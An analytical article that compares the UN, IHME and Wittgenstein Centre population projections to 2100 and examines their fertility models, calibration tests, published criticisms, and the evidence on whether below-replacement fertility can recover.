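For each country, the UN simulates 2,000 fertility paths to 2100. It combines each with a path for life expectancy and one for migration, spreads the births over mothers' ages and runs the cohort-component method. The middle 80 per cent of the 2,000 resulting populations form the 80 per cent interval. The medium variant is a single projection that uses the average fertility and life expectancy and the median migration.

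The UN adds up the countries within each simulated future before it calculates the interval for the world total, so errors in different countries can partly cancel. It allows for extra correlation between countries that share a border, a region or a colonial ruler after 1945. A new influence that lowered births on every continent at once could produce larger shared errors than these links imply.

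The life expectancy model has the same form as the model of fertility decline, with expected gains that depend on the current level. Gains are fast while countries are reducing deaths from infections, especially among children, and slower once most deaths come from chronic disease. In the long run the model adds about 1.25 years per decade for women, the rate at which the highest recorded age at death has risen in countries such as Sweden and Norway since about 1970. The UN then subtracts a projected gap between the sexes to get the figure for men. Its analysts overrode the model's default settings for 80 countries because the results looked too high in 56 and too low in 24.

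The UN began projecting migration probabilistically only in the 2024 edition. It projects each country's net migration rate with an equation like the one for low fertility, which moves the rate towards a long-run average, and adjusts the results so they sum to zero worldwide. Here too the analysts intervened, setting future rates by hand for 32 countries and assuming that two-thirds of Ukraine's refugees would return by 2026. The UN calls any long-range migration assumption "virtually guaranteed to prove incorrect", though for most countries the flows are small relative to the population.

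The simulations leave out errors in the starting population and uncertainty about past death and migration rates.

### The high and low variants

Alongside the intervals, the UN still publishes high and low variants, an older guide to uncertainty. These put every country's TFR half a child above or below its medium path. The 2024 edition phases the difference in, with 0.25 of a child for 2024–2028, 0.4 for 2029–2033 and 0.5 from 2034.

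The half child is a fixed convention, not an estimate of how much fertility is likely to vary, so the variants have no probabilities attached. They can still give a sensible range for a single country. In Raftery and colleagues' projections for Egypt, the two variants were close to the limits of the 80 per cent interval for fertility. But for Burkina Faso in 2100, Liu and colleagues' variants are 1.45 and 2.45 children per woman, while the 80 per cent interval reaches 3.33, so the high variant leaves out many of the outcomes that would produce the largest populations.

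For the world total, the high and low variants assume that fertility in every country differs from the medium projection by half a child, in the same direction, through 2100. In the error formula for world totals, this means a correlation of one between countries' errors. The difference also compounds over generations. By the rule of thumb, half a child above the UN's projected world TFR of 1.84 makes each generation about 11 per cent larger than the last, and half a child below makes it about 36 per cent smaller. The variants show how sensitive the total is to fertility, but they do not mark the limits of what is likely.

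### Testing the intervals

An 80 per cent interval is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of outcomes fall inside it. In an early test, Raftery, Gerland and colleagues fitted the model to data from 1950 to 1990 and made projections for 159 countries to 2010. They judged the intervals "reasonably well calibrated".

Liu and Raftery (2018), in *Accounting for Uncertainty About Past Values In Probabilistic Projections*, compared the UN's method at the time, which treated past fertility estimates as exact, with a version that allowed for errors in them. They used only data from before 2005 to forecast the total fertility rate of 201 countries in 2005–2010 and 2010–2015, or 402 outcomes in all.

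| | UN method at the time | Allowing for errors in past data |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in children per woman | 0.250 | 0.242 |
| Outcomes inside the 80 per cent interval | 74.0% | 79.6% |
| Outcomes inside the 95 per cent interval | 86.7% | 94.5% |

The old 95 per cent intervals missed about 53 outcomes, when they should have missed about 20. Errors in past data matter because they can be large. For Nigeria, the best survey figures for the total fertility rate had a typical error of 0.4 children when measured against the UN's estimates, and some indirect estimates were off by more than 1.3. The UN has allowed for such errors since its 2022 edition.

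This test is good evidence about fertility forecasts five or ten years ahead. It is weaker evidence for the 2024 edition's intervals, because the model's developers ran it themselves and it ended in 2015, before the UN's large misses for South Korea. The yearly version also includes a judgement about the size of the random disturbances. Liu and colleagues found that the fitted disturbances in the decline phase were under 0.02 children a year, about half the normal variation in stable rich countries, so they set a minimum of 0.04, which widened the intervals.

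Neither test ran long enough to show whether fertility settles near the assumed long-run levels. The evidence for those levels was limited from the start. When Raftery and colleagues first estimated how quickly fertility recovers, they had 54 five-year observations from 21 countries, fewer than three per country on average.

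## Why does IHME expect a smaller world in 2100 than the UN?

IHME expects fewer people mainly because its model has no built-in recovery from very low fertility. The UN assumes that fertility in each low-fertility country will move towards a long-run level, estimated partly from countries where birth rates have risen again. IHME uses women's schooling and access to contraception to project how many children each generation will have, and neither factor is a reason to expect a rise. In 2020, IHME's projection for 2100 was 2.1 billion below the UN's. The gap is now about 1.4 billion, nearly half of it in India and Pakistan.

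### Forecasting by generation

IHME's 2020 forecast, published in *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories* (Vollset, Goren and colleagues, 2020), uses completed cohort fertility instead of the TFR because later childbearing distorts the TFR. In countries below replacement between 1965 and 2017, the TFR rose in 29.4 per cent of country-years, while completed fertility rose in only 13.9 per cent. A forecaster who looks only at the TFR may therefore mistake a change in the timing of births for a recovery in fertility.

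Their regression for women born in a given year in a given country is:

completed fertility = β₀ + β₁ × met need + s(schooling) + η

- β₀ is a constant.
- Met need is the share of women using modern contraception among those who are fertile, sexually active and want to delay or avoid having a child. β₁ is the effect of that share on completed fertility.
- s(schooling) is a smooth curve fitted to women's average years of education. A curve allows an extra year to matter more in a country where girls leave school at 10 than in one where they leave at 18.
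- η is the part of completed fertility that the other terms leave unexplained. It follows a random walk, so each generation's value is the previous one's plus a random step.

IHME measures schooling and met need for contraception when the women are 25. Together, these two measures account for 80.5 per cent of the variance in completed fertility across all countries over 48 years. IHME then spreads each generation's births over the mothers' ages, adds up the births in each calendar year and uses the cohort-component method to project the population.

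The random walk matters a good deal because it preserves differences between countries that the UN's method shrinks. Suppose schooling and contraception point to 1.5 children per woman in a country, but the women who have just finished childbearing had 1.8. IHME's best guess is that women there will still have about 0.3 more children than the formula gives in 2100. The UN's equation for low-fertility countries moves fertility towards a long-run level. After each five-year step 89 per cent of the gap remains, so only about 17 per cent is left after 75 years. Vollset and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a strong assumption, but add that their world total would probably be even lower if countries drifted back towards the average.

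A forecast for 2100 also requires estimates of schooling and met need for women who will turn 25 as late as 2110. IHME gets these by extending each country's past rate of change, with more weight on recent years. ARCHub's *A new approach to fertility projections*, by Kenneth Howse of the Oxford Institute of Population Ageing, points out that this is also curve-fitting, which IHME accuses the UN of. IHME extrapolates the things it thinks drive births instead of births themselves.

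If every woman had 16 years of schooling and 95 per cent had access to contraception, IHME's model would give a world TFR of 1.41. The UN's then-current 2019 edition projected that fertility in low-fertility countries would converge on about 1.75. By the rule of thumb, after three generations a TFR of 1.75 leaves about 58 per cent of the starting generation, and 1.41 leaves about 30 per cent.

Vollset and colleagues also refitted the UN's fertility recovery model to all countries below replacement, including those the UN had left out, and the average long-run fertility rate fell to 1.48 births per woman. The UN's 2024 edition projects an average of 1.62 for such countries in 2100, roughly halfway between its old figure and IHME's refit.

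### The 2024 revision

IHME revised the fertility model four years later. Bhattacharjee, Schumacher and colleagues (2024), in *Global fertility in 204 countries and territories, 1950–2021, with forecasts to 2100*, added two explanatory variables, the death rate of children under 5 and the number of people per unit of habitable land. They averaged three versions of the regression, with two, three and four variables. The fullest is

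ln((C − 0.7) ÷ (10 − C)) = β₀ + s(schooling) + β₂ × met need + β₃ × under-5 mortality + β₄ × density + ε

where C is completed fertility and ε is the unexplained part. The left-hand side keeps C between 0.7 and 10 children. In the 2020 model the lower limit was 1, which left little room for a country like South Korea.

To test the model, the team withheld the data from 2007 to 2021, forecast birth rates for those years and calculated

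skill = 1 − (model's typical error ÷ typical error if birth rates had stayed at their 2007 level)

For every age group of mothers, the model predicted birth rates better than an assumption of no change would have. That standard was easy to beat because birth rates were falling in much of the world in those years.

The new study forecasts a global TFR of 1.83 in 2050 and 1.59 in 2100, compared with 1.66 for 2100 in the 2020 forecast. The downward revision for 2100 is larger in rich countries, from 1.59 to 1.37, and larger still in South Korea, from 1.24 to 0.82. Annual births are forecast to fall from 129 million in 2021 to 72 million in 2100, compared with about 93 million at the end of the century in the Wittgenstein Centre's medium scenario.

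The study gives no new total for world population, so comparisons with the UN still use the 2020 projection of 8.79 billion. Vollset and colleagues calculated that changing the level at which low fertility settles by 0.1 changes the population in 2100 by about 528 million. As a rough estimate, a drop of 0.07 would then remove about 370 million people and leave roughly 8.4 billion. The true effect could differ, since the two studies also disagree about the decades before 2100.

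The demographer Melinda Mills, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study using modelling to predict decline*, called the 2024 study's approach and results similar to the UN's. That seems fair for the estimates of past fertility, but less so for the end of the century. At the UN's projected fertility rate for 2100, 1.84 children per woman, each generation would be about 12 per cent smaller than the last. At IHME's 1.59, it would be about 24 per cent smaller. The gap between the two forecasts has narrowed only slightly since 2020, from 0.28 of a child to 0.25, because both institutions have lowered their forecasts.

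### Where the gap lies

IHME's 2020 forecast has a smaller population in 2100 than the UN's 2019 edition almost entirely because it has fewer births. Between 2017 and 2100, it has 2.17 billion fewer births and about 0.08 billion fewer deaths, which leaves 2.09 billion fewer people. Vollset and colleagues attributed a third of the gap to a faster fall in fertility in sub-Saharan Africa and two-thirds to lower fertility in countries already below replacement, especially China and India. IHME had 702 million fewer people than the UN in sub-Saharan Africa, 584 million fewer in South Asia, and 447 million fewer in East Asia, South-East Asia and Oceania.

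The UN has issued two editions since then, and the pattern has changed. The table gives the projected population in 2100 in millions.

| | IHME, 2020 | UN, 2019 edition | UN, 2024 edition | UN 2024 minus IHME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,093 | 1,450 | 1,505 | +412 |
| Pakistan | 248 | 403 | 511 | +263 |
| China | 732 | 1,065 | 633 | −99 |
| Nigeria | 791 | 733 | 477 | −314 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 3,071 | 3,775 | about 3,350 | about +280 |
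| World | 8,786 | 10,875 | 10,180 | +1,394 |

The UN has accepted IHME's criticism on China and now puts fertility there even lower than IHME forecast. Demographers attacked IHME's forecast as too low, but it was too high for China: it had the TFR falling to 1.42 around 2030 and then edging up, and the UN already puts it at 1.01.

The UN has also closed about 60 per cent of its gap with IHME for sub-Saharan Africa, mostly by cutting its projection for Nigeria by a third. IHME's figure for Nigeria was above the UN's even in 2020, although IHME expected fertility there to fall to 1.69 births per woman. One likely reason is the starting population. IHME began with 206 million Nigerians in 2017 and the UN with about 191 million, a difference of 8 per cent, and their projections for 2100 also differed by 8 per cent. The UN's projection for the rest of sub-Saharan Africa is still about 590 million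 above IHME's. The Democratic Republic of the Congo (431 million in the UN's projection against 246 million in IHME's) and Ethiopia (367 million against 223 million) account for more than half of that difference.

The UN and IHME projections for South Asia have moved apart since 2019, as the UN has raised its figures for India and Pakistan. The two countries now account for 675 million of the remaining gap of 1.4 billion, and the UN's figure for Pakistan is more than twice IHME's. IHME expects a TFR of 1.29 in India and 1.31 in Pakistan by 2100. India's fertility is already near or below replacement, so the UN and IHME disagree mainly about the level at which it will settle. For Pakistan, where IHME estimated a TFR of about 3.4 in 2017, the speed of the decline also matters.

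Howse asked, about the 2020 forecast, whether countries like India and Bangladesh will end up with fertility closer to East Asia's or to Denmark's and Sweden's. Different assumptions about this now account for more of the gap between IHME and the UN than China does.

### The Wittgenstein Centre's method

Schooling is also central to the Wittgenstein Centre's projections. IHME uses a generation's average schooling to predict its average fertility, whereas the Centre divides the population into education groups, each with its own birth and death rates, and projects the groups forward.

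Suppose that women without secondary schooling in some country have 5 children each and women with it have 2.5. If 30 per cent of women have secondary schooling, the average is 4.25. When that share rises to 80 per cent, the average falls to 3.0, even though neither group has changed its behaviour. Much of this shift can be predicted decades ahead, because the girls now in school will be the mothers of the 2040s.

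The Centre combines statistical models with expert judgement to set birth rates for each group. It consulted more than 550 population experts for its 2014 projections, according to a 2020 article by demographers in The Conversation. Countries with low fertility then converge slowly on a TFR of 1.75, which they reached in 2200 in the Centre's earlier projections. The Centre therefore agrees with IHME that education will bring African fertility down quickly, and with the UN that very low fertility will partly recover.

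The effect is visible in figures that the Population Reference Bureau compared in 2020. For sub-Saharan Africa in 2100, the UN projected 3.8 billion people, IHME 3.1 billion and the Wittgenstein Centre 2.6 billion. Subtracting these from the world totals leaves about 7.1 billion people in the rest of the world for the UN, 5.7 billion for IHME and between 6.7 and 6.9 billion for the Centre. The Centre's projection was lower than IHME's for sub-Saharan Africa but close to the UN's for the rest of the world as a whole.

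Since then its projections have moved closer to the UN's. In 2014 it projected 9 billion people for 2100, according to Medical Xpress (2020). Pielke puts the 2018 edition's total at 9.3 billion, while a news report on e-mc2.gr puts it at about 9.5 billion. The 2023 edition's total is 9.88 billion, 0.3 billion below the UN's. In the e-mc2.gr report, the Vienna demographer Tomáš Sobotka attributes the increase to better child survival in lower-income countries, both observed and expected, and to higher fertility estimates for some large countries, including Pakistan.

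Pielke objects that the Centre has been raising its projections while the UN lowered its own, and thinks climate research should not depend on one small group's scenarios. The opposite revisions are less worrying than they sound, because the two projections started far apart and met near 10 billion. But their agreement is weaker evidence for that number than agreement between independent projections would be, because the Centre takes its starting population from the UN and both expect fertility to recover from very low levels. If fertility does not recover, both totals are too high.

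### Objections to IHME's inputs

*The Lancet* published IHME's forecast in 2020 and a set of letters criticizing it a year later. In one of them, *Trends in population health and demography*, the demographers Stuart Gietel-Basten and Sobotka (2021) and their co-signatories object that some of IHME's starting data differ substantially from those of the UN and national statistical offices. Gietel-Basten and Sobotka disclosed that they had both worked on the Wittgenstein Centre's forecasts.

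IHME's forecast for South Korea was too high from the first year, even though IHME had criticised the UN for expecting fertility there to recover. It put the country's total fertility rate in 2017 at 1.24, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.18 to 1.30, but the recorded average for 2015–2020 was about 1.0. It then forecast 1.24 again for 2100. IHME's 2024 study corrected this, with an estimate of 0.82 for 2021.

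Their second objection is that the forecast relies partly on its own projections. Only women born up to 1968 had finished having children, so IHME partly projected the completed fertility of those born between 1969 and 2002. It then used the observed and projected figures together to forecast the fertility of women born up to 2085. Gietel-Basten and Sobotka argue that the results depend on very uncertain estimates of met need for contraception.

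In IHME's reply in the same issue, Vollset, Smith and colleagues (2021) wrote that their data and models were transparent and peer-reviewed and followed the international reporting guidelines for health estimates. This answers a complaint about secrecy better than one about accuracy, because the figure for South Korea is still wrong even though anyone can inspect it.

Gietel-Basten and Sobotka also thought IHME was too cautious about gains in life expectancy. IHME replied that mortality has almost no effect on population, and that life expectancy had recently stagnated in many countries, so its life expectancy forecasts might even be too optimistic. "Almost no effect" is a slight overstatement, but longer lives also added only 6 per cent to the invented island's population.

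The letter describes IHME's migration results as seemingly contradictory, and some of the country figures look odd. IHME's model relates migration partly to the difference between birth and death rates, and it puts India and China among the three countries with the most immigration in 2100. In its forecast, the United Arab Emirates peaks at 10.2 million people in 2029 and shrinks to 3.5 million, although the UN estimates that it already had about 11 million in 2024. Samoa grows from 0.2 million people to 1.1 million, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.08 million to 3.6 million. Vollset and colleagues warned in the original article that migration data are scarce and that their migration forecasts are very uncertain. Migration errors can make a single country's forecast useless, but they mostly cancel in the world total.

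The projections for Chad and Niger are harder to discount, because their growth comes from births. IHME projects that Chad will grow from 15 million people to 123 million and Niger from 21 million to 185 million. It acknowledges that poor countries with limited food production may not be able to sustain such populations, and that neither its model nor the UN's models take this into account.

### Is schooling a cause?

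Vollset and colleagues call their model causal and offer its scenarios to guide policy. If all countries met the UN's 2030 goals for schooling and contraception, the model projects 6.29 billion people in 2100, 2.5 billion fewer than in the reference scenario. If progress is slow, it projects 13.6 billion. Most of the difference comes from high-fertility countries. Nigeria's TFR in 2100 ranges from 1.57 to 3.11 across the scenarios, while China's ranges only from 1.41 to 1.47.

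The statistician Leontine Alkema, who helped to develop the UN's fertility model, rejects the causal claim. Alkema (2020), in *The Global Burden of Disease fertility forecasts*, concludes that IHME's statements about the effect of family planning on fertility cannot guide policy. Schooling tends to rise along with incomes, city living and child survival, and any of these might explain part of its apparent effect on fertility. IHME tested one of them and found that adding the urban share of the population improved the fit by only 0.01. But the improvement would also be small if schooling were standing in for urban life, because a variable that moves closely with schooling adds little to a model that already includes it.

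This matters less for the reference scenario than for the others, because a forecast based on a correlation can be right as long as the correlation lasts. IHME makes a similar argument against the UN, whose curves depend on time alone and so assume that the real causes will go on changing as they have before. The other scenarios need more than a correlation, because they describe what would happen if governments expanded schooling and contraception much faster than usual, perhaps without the changes that normally come with them.

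Alkema is also concerned that IHME may overestimate the fall in fertility where few women use modern contraception, because nobody had validated its assumptions about rising met need. Met need counts only women who want to avoid or delay a birth, so in a country where most women want six children, it could reach 100 per cent while fertility remained very high.

Another of the letters, O'Sullivan (2021), gives a reason to suspect that this had already begun. IHME's model shows fertility decline in sub-Saharan Africa speeding up from 2006, but data from the UN and PRB do not. She suggests that the model relies too heavily on schooling and that its 25-year lag, from a woman's education at 25 to her completed fertility at 50, hides the slowdown of the late 1990s. But the UN has since made a large cut to its projection for Nigeria, which suggests that its earlier expectations for African fertility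 were too high.

Maternal health researchers Maaløe, Housseine and colleagues (2021) objected that IHME had left out child survival. They argue that parents plan smaller families once they see their children survive, so saving newborns does not simply add to population growth. IHME's 2024 model includes under-5 mortality, but not as a separate policy scenario.

Alkema also found that IHME had not tested how well its 2020 method predicted fertility data withheld from it, and that the comparison in which IHME reported smaller errors than the UN's models may have favoured IHME's method. The 2024 test withheld 15 years of data, which partly answers the first criticism. But it used unchanged birth rates as its benchmark, so it does not settle whether IHME or the UN forecasts better.

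The high share of variance that IHME's two variables explain does not settle it either, because completed fertility varied so widely across all countries and 48 years. If its typical spread was 2 children, an illustrative figure, the unexplained 19.5 per cent of the variance corresponds to a typical error of 2 × √0.195, or about 0.9 of a child. The disagreement over long-run fertility, 1.75 against 1.41, is about a third of a child. Much of the unexplained variance probably comes from high-fertility countries, but the variables also explain differences among low-fertility countries poorly. Women in Sweden and Singapore are well educated and have good access to contraception, yet IHME estimated the 2017 TFR at 1.84 in Sweden and 1.26 in Singapore.

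## Will birth rates below replacement last?

The UN expects very low fertility to recover to an average of about 1.6 children per woman, while IHME expects little or no recovery. A return to the replacement rate of 2.1 would be a far larger change than either projects. The main argument for expecting one is that high-fertility families will make up a growing share of the population, not that typical couples will have more children.

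### Later births and fewer births

Part of any recovery in birth rates could come from timing alone. Suppose that 1,000 women reach each age every year and that each has one child, at 25, so there are 1,000 births a year. The age at childbirth then rises steadily from 25 to 26 over ten years. Only nine years' worth of women give birth in that time, because the tenth group has not yet reached the new age. Births fall to 900 a year, although every woman still has one child. When the age stops rising, births return to 1,000 a year.

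Demographers call this temporary drop a tempo effect. The usual formula, which John Bongaarts and Griffith Feeney published in 1998, is

TFR = (1 − r) × TFR*

where r is the number of years by which the mean age at birth rises in one calendar year, and TFR* is what the rate would have been if the mean age had not changed. If r is 0.1, women who will end up with 1.8 children each produce a TFR of only 1.62. The distortion depends on how fast the age is rising, not on how high it is. Bongaarts and Sobotka, in *Demographic explanation for the recent rise in European fertility*, simulated a population in which 90 per cent of women always become mothers, while the mean age at first birth rises from 25 to 30 over 50 years. The yearly rate of first births falls from 0.9 to 0.62 when postponement is fastest, then climbs back to 0.9.

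Similarly, Europe's TFR rose from 1.37 in 1999 to 1.56 in 2008, and the number of countries below 1.3 fell from 16 in 2002 to one in 2008. Spain's TFR rose from 1.16 to 1.46, almost entirely through first births. Bongaarts and Sobotka's preferred measure, which adjusts for timing and for how many children women already have, hardly changed in those years, and they concluded that Europe's recovery came mostly from a slowdown in the postponement of births. The recovery added about 0.2 children per woman to the TFR, which supports the UN's assumption that very low rates can rise but gives no sign of a return to replacement. Myrskylä, Goldstein and Cheng argued in *New Cohort Fertility Forecasts for the Developed World* that falling yearly rates mostly reflected later births, but even they forecast only about 1.8 children each for women born in 1975.

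The tempo effect in today's lowest-fertility countries may be modest. According to Global Issues' *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?* (2025), the mean age of childbearing in China, India and the more developed regions has risen by about three years since 1995. At that pace, roughly 0.1 years per year, adjusting for the tempo effect would raise China's TFR from 1.01 to only about 1.12. But the effect could grow before it disappears. *Post-transitional fertility* argues that China and many other countries new to low fertility are at the start of a long shift towards later births.

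### Rich countries after 2010

In a more hopeful 2009 paper in *Nature*, Mikko Myrskylä, Hans-Peter Kohler and Francesco Billari compared countries' fertility with their scores on the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. In 2005, more developed countries generally had lower fertility, but among the most developed, fertility was higher where development was higher. If that pattern held, further development would eventually push birth rates back up.

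By 2019, fertility no longer rose at the highest levels of development, though it seemed to stop falling there. IIASA's *Is low fertility really an economic threat?*, which summarises a commentary by Wolfgang Lutz and Guillaume Marois, also reports that the latest data do not support a rebound with development.

The Nordic countries had been the best examples of the rebound in birth rates, and their generous parental leave and childcare seemed to explain it. *Demographic Transitions* (Fernández-Villaverde and Guner, 2026) uses UN data to compare total fertility rates in 2010 and 2023 in countries that were already at 2.1 or below.

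| Country | 2010 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 2.02 | 1.64 |
| Sweden | 1.97 | 1.43 |
| Norway | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Finland | 1.86 | 1.28 |
| Chile | 1.84 | 1.17 |
| China | 1.69 | 1.00 |
| South Korea | 1.23 | 0.72 |

Renewed postponement of births probably explains some, but not most, of the fall in Nordic fertility. For postponement alone to have lowered Finland's fertility rate from 1.86 to 1.28, the mean age at birth would have had to rise by about 0.3 years every year, much faster than it did. Bongaarts and Sobotka (2012) expected the end of postponement to keep raising European rates, perhaps after a few years of recession. Instead, rates in the Nordic countries fell well below their 2010 levels.

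### Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's model

*Terra Incognita*, the August 2026 paper by Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, uses a much larger sample. They fitted a single-factor model to fertility in 236 countries since 1950. A model of this kind splits each country's fertility into two main parts:

fertility = country's sensitivity × common component + country's own trend

The common component, which captures whatever moves fertility everywhere at once, peaked in 1978, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World*. Today's declines come from the countries' own trends, of which 219 are negative and none is levelling off. Most of the fall has happened outside the rich countries and among poorer, less educated women. This pattern is unexpected under IHME's model, in which rising schooling explains much of the decline.

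Aris reports a forecast that the world's population will peak at about 9 billion around 2056, some 30 years before the UN's peak and 1.3 billion below it. The forecast is bold because, by the UN's reckoning, today's youthful age structure alone will add about 1.4 billion people by 2054, bringing the total to about 9.6 billion. A peak of 9 billion therefore requires roughly 600 million fewer births over three decades than replacement fertility would produce, or 20 million fewer a year. World fertility would have to average about 1.9 births per woman over those decades, and even IHME does not project it to reach 1.83 until 2050.

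The 219 negative trends are weaker evidence about the future than they seem. Nearly every country had higher fertility in 1950 than it has now, so its trend over the period would be negative even if its fertility had recently stopped falling. The finding that none is levelling off is more informative, but levelling off has also been a poor guide to later fertility. Fertility in much of Europe rose for a decade after 1998, then fell again.

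Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a small rebound in fertility as tempo effects fade and little further rise without a large change in society, though they allow that AI or a changing mix of people could alter this (conclusion, reproduced in part in Sawyer 2026, *New Paper*). Their guesses for long-run fertility are near 1 in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America, near 1.5 in Northern Europe and 1.8 in very religious societies. An independent forecast, *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*, also projects a modest average rise by 2038 among 44 populations that had a TFR below 1.5 in 2023, but all 44 remain below 1.5. The UN projects that nine of them will rise above that level.

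### "Modernity itself"

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick consider changing preferences, smartphones and house prices as explanations for such a widespread fall. They think smartphones speed up the decline more than they cause it, and that the overall effect of higher house prices is unclear because they make owners richer and renters poorer. They keep changing preferences as an explanation "more by elimination than by conviction". Their own conjecture is that modern life, organised around large institutions and formal credentials, makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. They add that because children come in whole numbers, it takes very little to lower a generation's average from 1.8 children to 1.3.

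That last claim is less striking than it sounds. Suppose that in one generation 10 per cent of women have no children, 20 per cent have one, 50 per cent have two and 20 per cent have three, an average of 1.8. In a later generation the shares are 20, 35, 40 and 5 per cent, an average of 1.3. No share changes by more than 15 percentage points, but half of all women have one child fewer than their counterparts did. The same is true of any fall of 0.5 made up entirely of one-child reductions.

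The emphasis on third children fits the data. In *Childless or Child-fewer?*, Geruso and Spears (2025) compared women born 20 years apart in advanced economies. Completed fertility fell by an average of 0.25 children per woman, with 38 per cent of the fall due to rising childlessness and 62 per cent to smaller families among mothers. In the most recent generation, mothers averaged fewer than 2.1 children in 12 of 31 countries, so fertility there would be below replacement even if every woman became a mother.

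The conjecture is harder to test than the explanations it replaces, because "modernity" covers credentials, large employers, women's position at work and men's position at home, and almost every country has become more modern by some measure while its fertility fell. It also doesn't explain, on its own, why Sweden, a thoroughly modern country, has about twice South Korea's fertility. In *Babies and the Macroeconomy*, the economist Claudia Goldin argues that such differences arise because the countries with the lowest rates today grew rich very quickly after long stagnation, and their beliefs and traditions changed more slowly than their economies. Her account leaves more room for recovery, since beliefs might catch up. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also cite the gap between women's position outside the home and men's inside it, but they expect East Asia's fertility to stay near one child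 per woman.

### Has any country come back?

Completed cohort fertility is the better test of recovery because the timing of births does not distort it. In the Human Fertility Database, which covers mostly rich countries with good birth registers, completed fertility has fallen below 1.9 in 24 countries, and no later generation in any of them has reached 2.1 (Geruso and Spears, 2026, quoted in the economics blog post *Can fertility return to replacement levels?*, 2026). Geruso and Spears's paper, *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, concludes that persistent low fertility is a likely future.

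This is the strongest evidence against a return to replacement, but the sample is small and the follow-up short. Even if the 24 countries were independent cases, each could have had about a 12 per cent chance of returning and it would still be plausible that none did. They are not independent, since most are European and went through the same decades. The database ends with women born around 1979, so for many countries it covers only one or two decades of later generations in which fertility could have recovered.

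The cut-off also affects which countries count as recoveries. The United States is excluded because its completed fertility never fell as low as 1.9, even though it rose from an average of 1.99 children for women born in 1958 to 2.20 for those born in 1978. Outside the database, Mongolia's yearly fertility rate fell from 7.3 in 1974 to below 2 by 2005 and then rose sharply, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *A New Normal*. These cases show that fertility can rise again from just below replacement, but none of them began from a rate as low as 1.3.

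The record of the 24 countries also does not show whether the UN or IHME is right, because a rise from 1.3 to 1.6 births per woman would be consistent with it.

### South Korea since 2023

The sharpest current recovery is in South Korea, the country with the lowest fertility. After small rises in 2024 and 2025, births in the first nine months of 2026 were 14.3 per cent higher than a year earlier, the fastest growth for that period since records began in 1981 (The Korea Times, *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record*, 2026). The total fertility rate in the third quarter was 0.90. If the annual figure matches it, fertility will have risen by 0.18 in three years. The UN's equation for low fertility, applied earlier to China, gave a rise of 0.27 over 25 years.

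Part of the increase in births comes from the echo boomers, the large generation born between 1991 and 1995, who are now in their early thirties. But a larger number of women hardly affects the TFR, which is calculated from births per woman at each age. Lee (2026), in *Demographic Decomposition of the Recent Rebound in Live Births and Its Implications*, found that in 2024 higher birth rates added 9,149 births, while the shrinking number of women of childbearing age reduced births by 851.

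Lee also examined marriage, since most births in South Korea are to married women. Among women aged 25 to 44, higher fertility among wives in their thirties added 14,465 births in 2024, while a fall in the share of women who were married removed 8,532. Couples who had postponed weddings during the pandemic were marrying and having first children, which raised fertility among wives even as the married share kept falling. Such a backlog is temporary, and Lee considers it too early to call the rebound structural.

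Changes in the timing of births could account for most of the rise. The mean age of South Korean mothers rose by about 1.4 years between 2015 and 2023, or 0.18 a year. By Bongaarts and Feeney's formula, the 2023 fertility rate of 0.72 would have been about 0.87 if women had not been postponing births. This estimate is rough, and mothers are still getting older, but a country's rate could plausibly rise from 0.72 to 0.9 without women having more children over their lives.

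Marriages in South Korea, which usually lead births by about two years, fell by 11.7 per cent in September 2026. The government attributed this to a holiday and to couples waiting for a newlywed payment that starts in 2027. Marriages over the first nine months were still up by 3.4 per cent, according to Kim (2026) on the Korean news site iNews24. Births will probably keep rising for a year or two. But even if fertility stays at 0.9, each generation will be about 43 per cent as large as the last.

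### What family policy has achieved

Governments can change the yearly fertility rate. In 1966 Romania banned abortion and made modern contraception almost unobtainable, and its TFR nearly doubled within a year, from 1.9 to 3.7. The increase faded as people found ways around the ban, and *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* reports that the ban had no effect on completed fertility. In Sweden, according to Bongaarts and Sobotka, longer parental leave encouraged couples to have their next child sooner. The TFR jumped around 1991, but the measure adjusted for the timing of births was much steadier.

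Cash payments have had measurable but small effects. Spain paid parents 2,500 euros per birth between 2007 and 2010. Libertad González and Sofia Trommlerová found that birth rates rose by about 3 per cent when the payment began and fell by about 6 per cent when it ended. At a TFR of 1.4, a 3 per cent rise adds about 0.04 children per woman, while reaching replacement would require a 50 per cent rise. Larger programmes might do more, but spending does not guarantee higher birth rates. Singapore has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood support for 2026, yet its TFR fell from 0.97 in 2024 to 0.87 in 2025.

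Adserà judges in *How Fertility Trends Reflect Global as Well as Local Influences* that policies to raise birth rates have had limited success in the West and in East Asia. Most evaluations measure births for only a few years after a policy changes, which makes it hard to distinguish additional births from births that parents would otherwise have had later. Fertility might also have fallen further without family policy, and comparing it with the replacement level does not account for this.

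### Sub-Saharan Africa

In most of sub-Saharan Africa fertility is still above replacement, so the immediate question is how fast it will fall. PRB's *Beyond the Headlines* puts the total fertility rate for the whole continent at 4.1, with a range from 1.2 in Mauritius to 6.0 in Chad. The speed of the decline has a large effect on the world total because Africa's share of world population is set to grow from 19 per cent in 2025 to 26 per cent in 2050, according to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025).

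Countries that began the transition later have generally gone through it faster. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner found that, once the decline had started, the birth rate fell each year by 0.20 births per 1,000 inhabitants in Denmark and 0.36 in Great Britain, where the decline began in the 1880s. In Brazil and Turkey, which started in the 1950s, the yearly fall was about 0.6. Ethiopia, which started in 1994, has averaged 0.69, and Liberia 0.51.

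Fertility has not fallen steadily. Kenya's surveys gave a TFR of 4.7 in 1998, 4.9 in 2003 and 4.6 in 2008–09. The demographers Endale Kebede, Anne Goujon and Wolfgang Lutz attributed such stalls partly to economic crises in the 1980s, which interrupted the schooling of girls who would be having children twenty years later. Another demographer, Bruno Schoumaker, showed that some apparent stalls were errors in the surveys.

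The latest Demographic and Health Surveys show fertility falling again.

| Country | Earlier TFR | Latest TFR | Fall per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | 6.0 (2010) | 4.4 (2021) | 1.5 |
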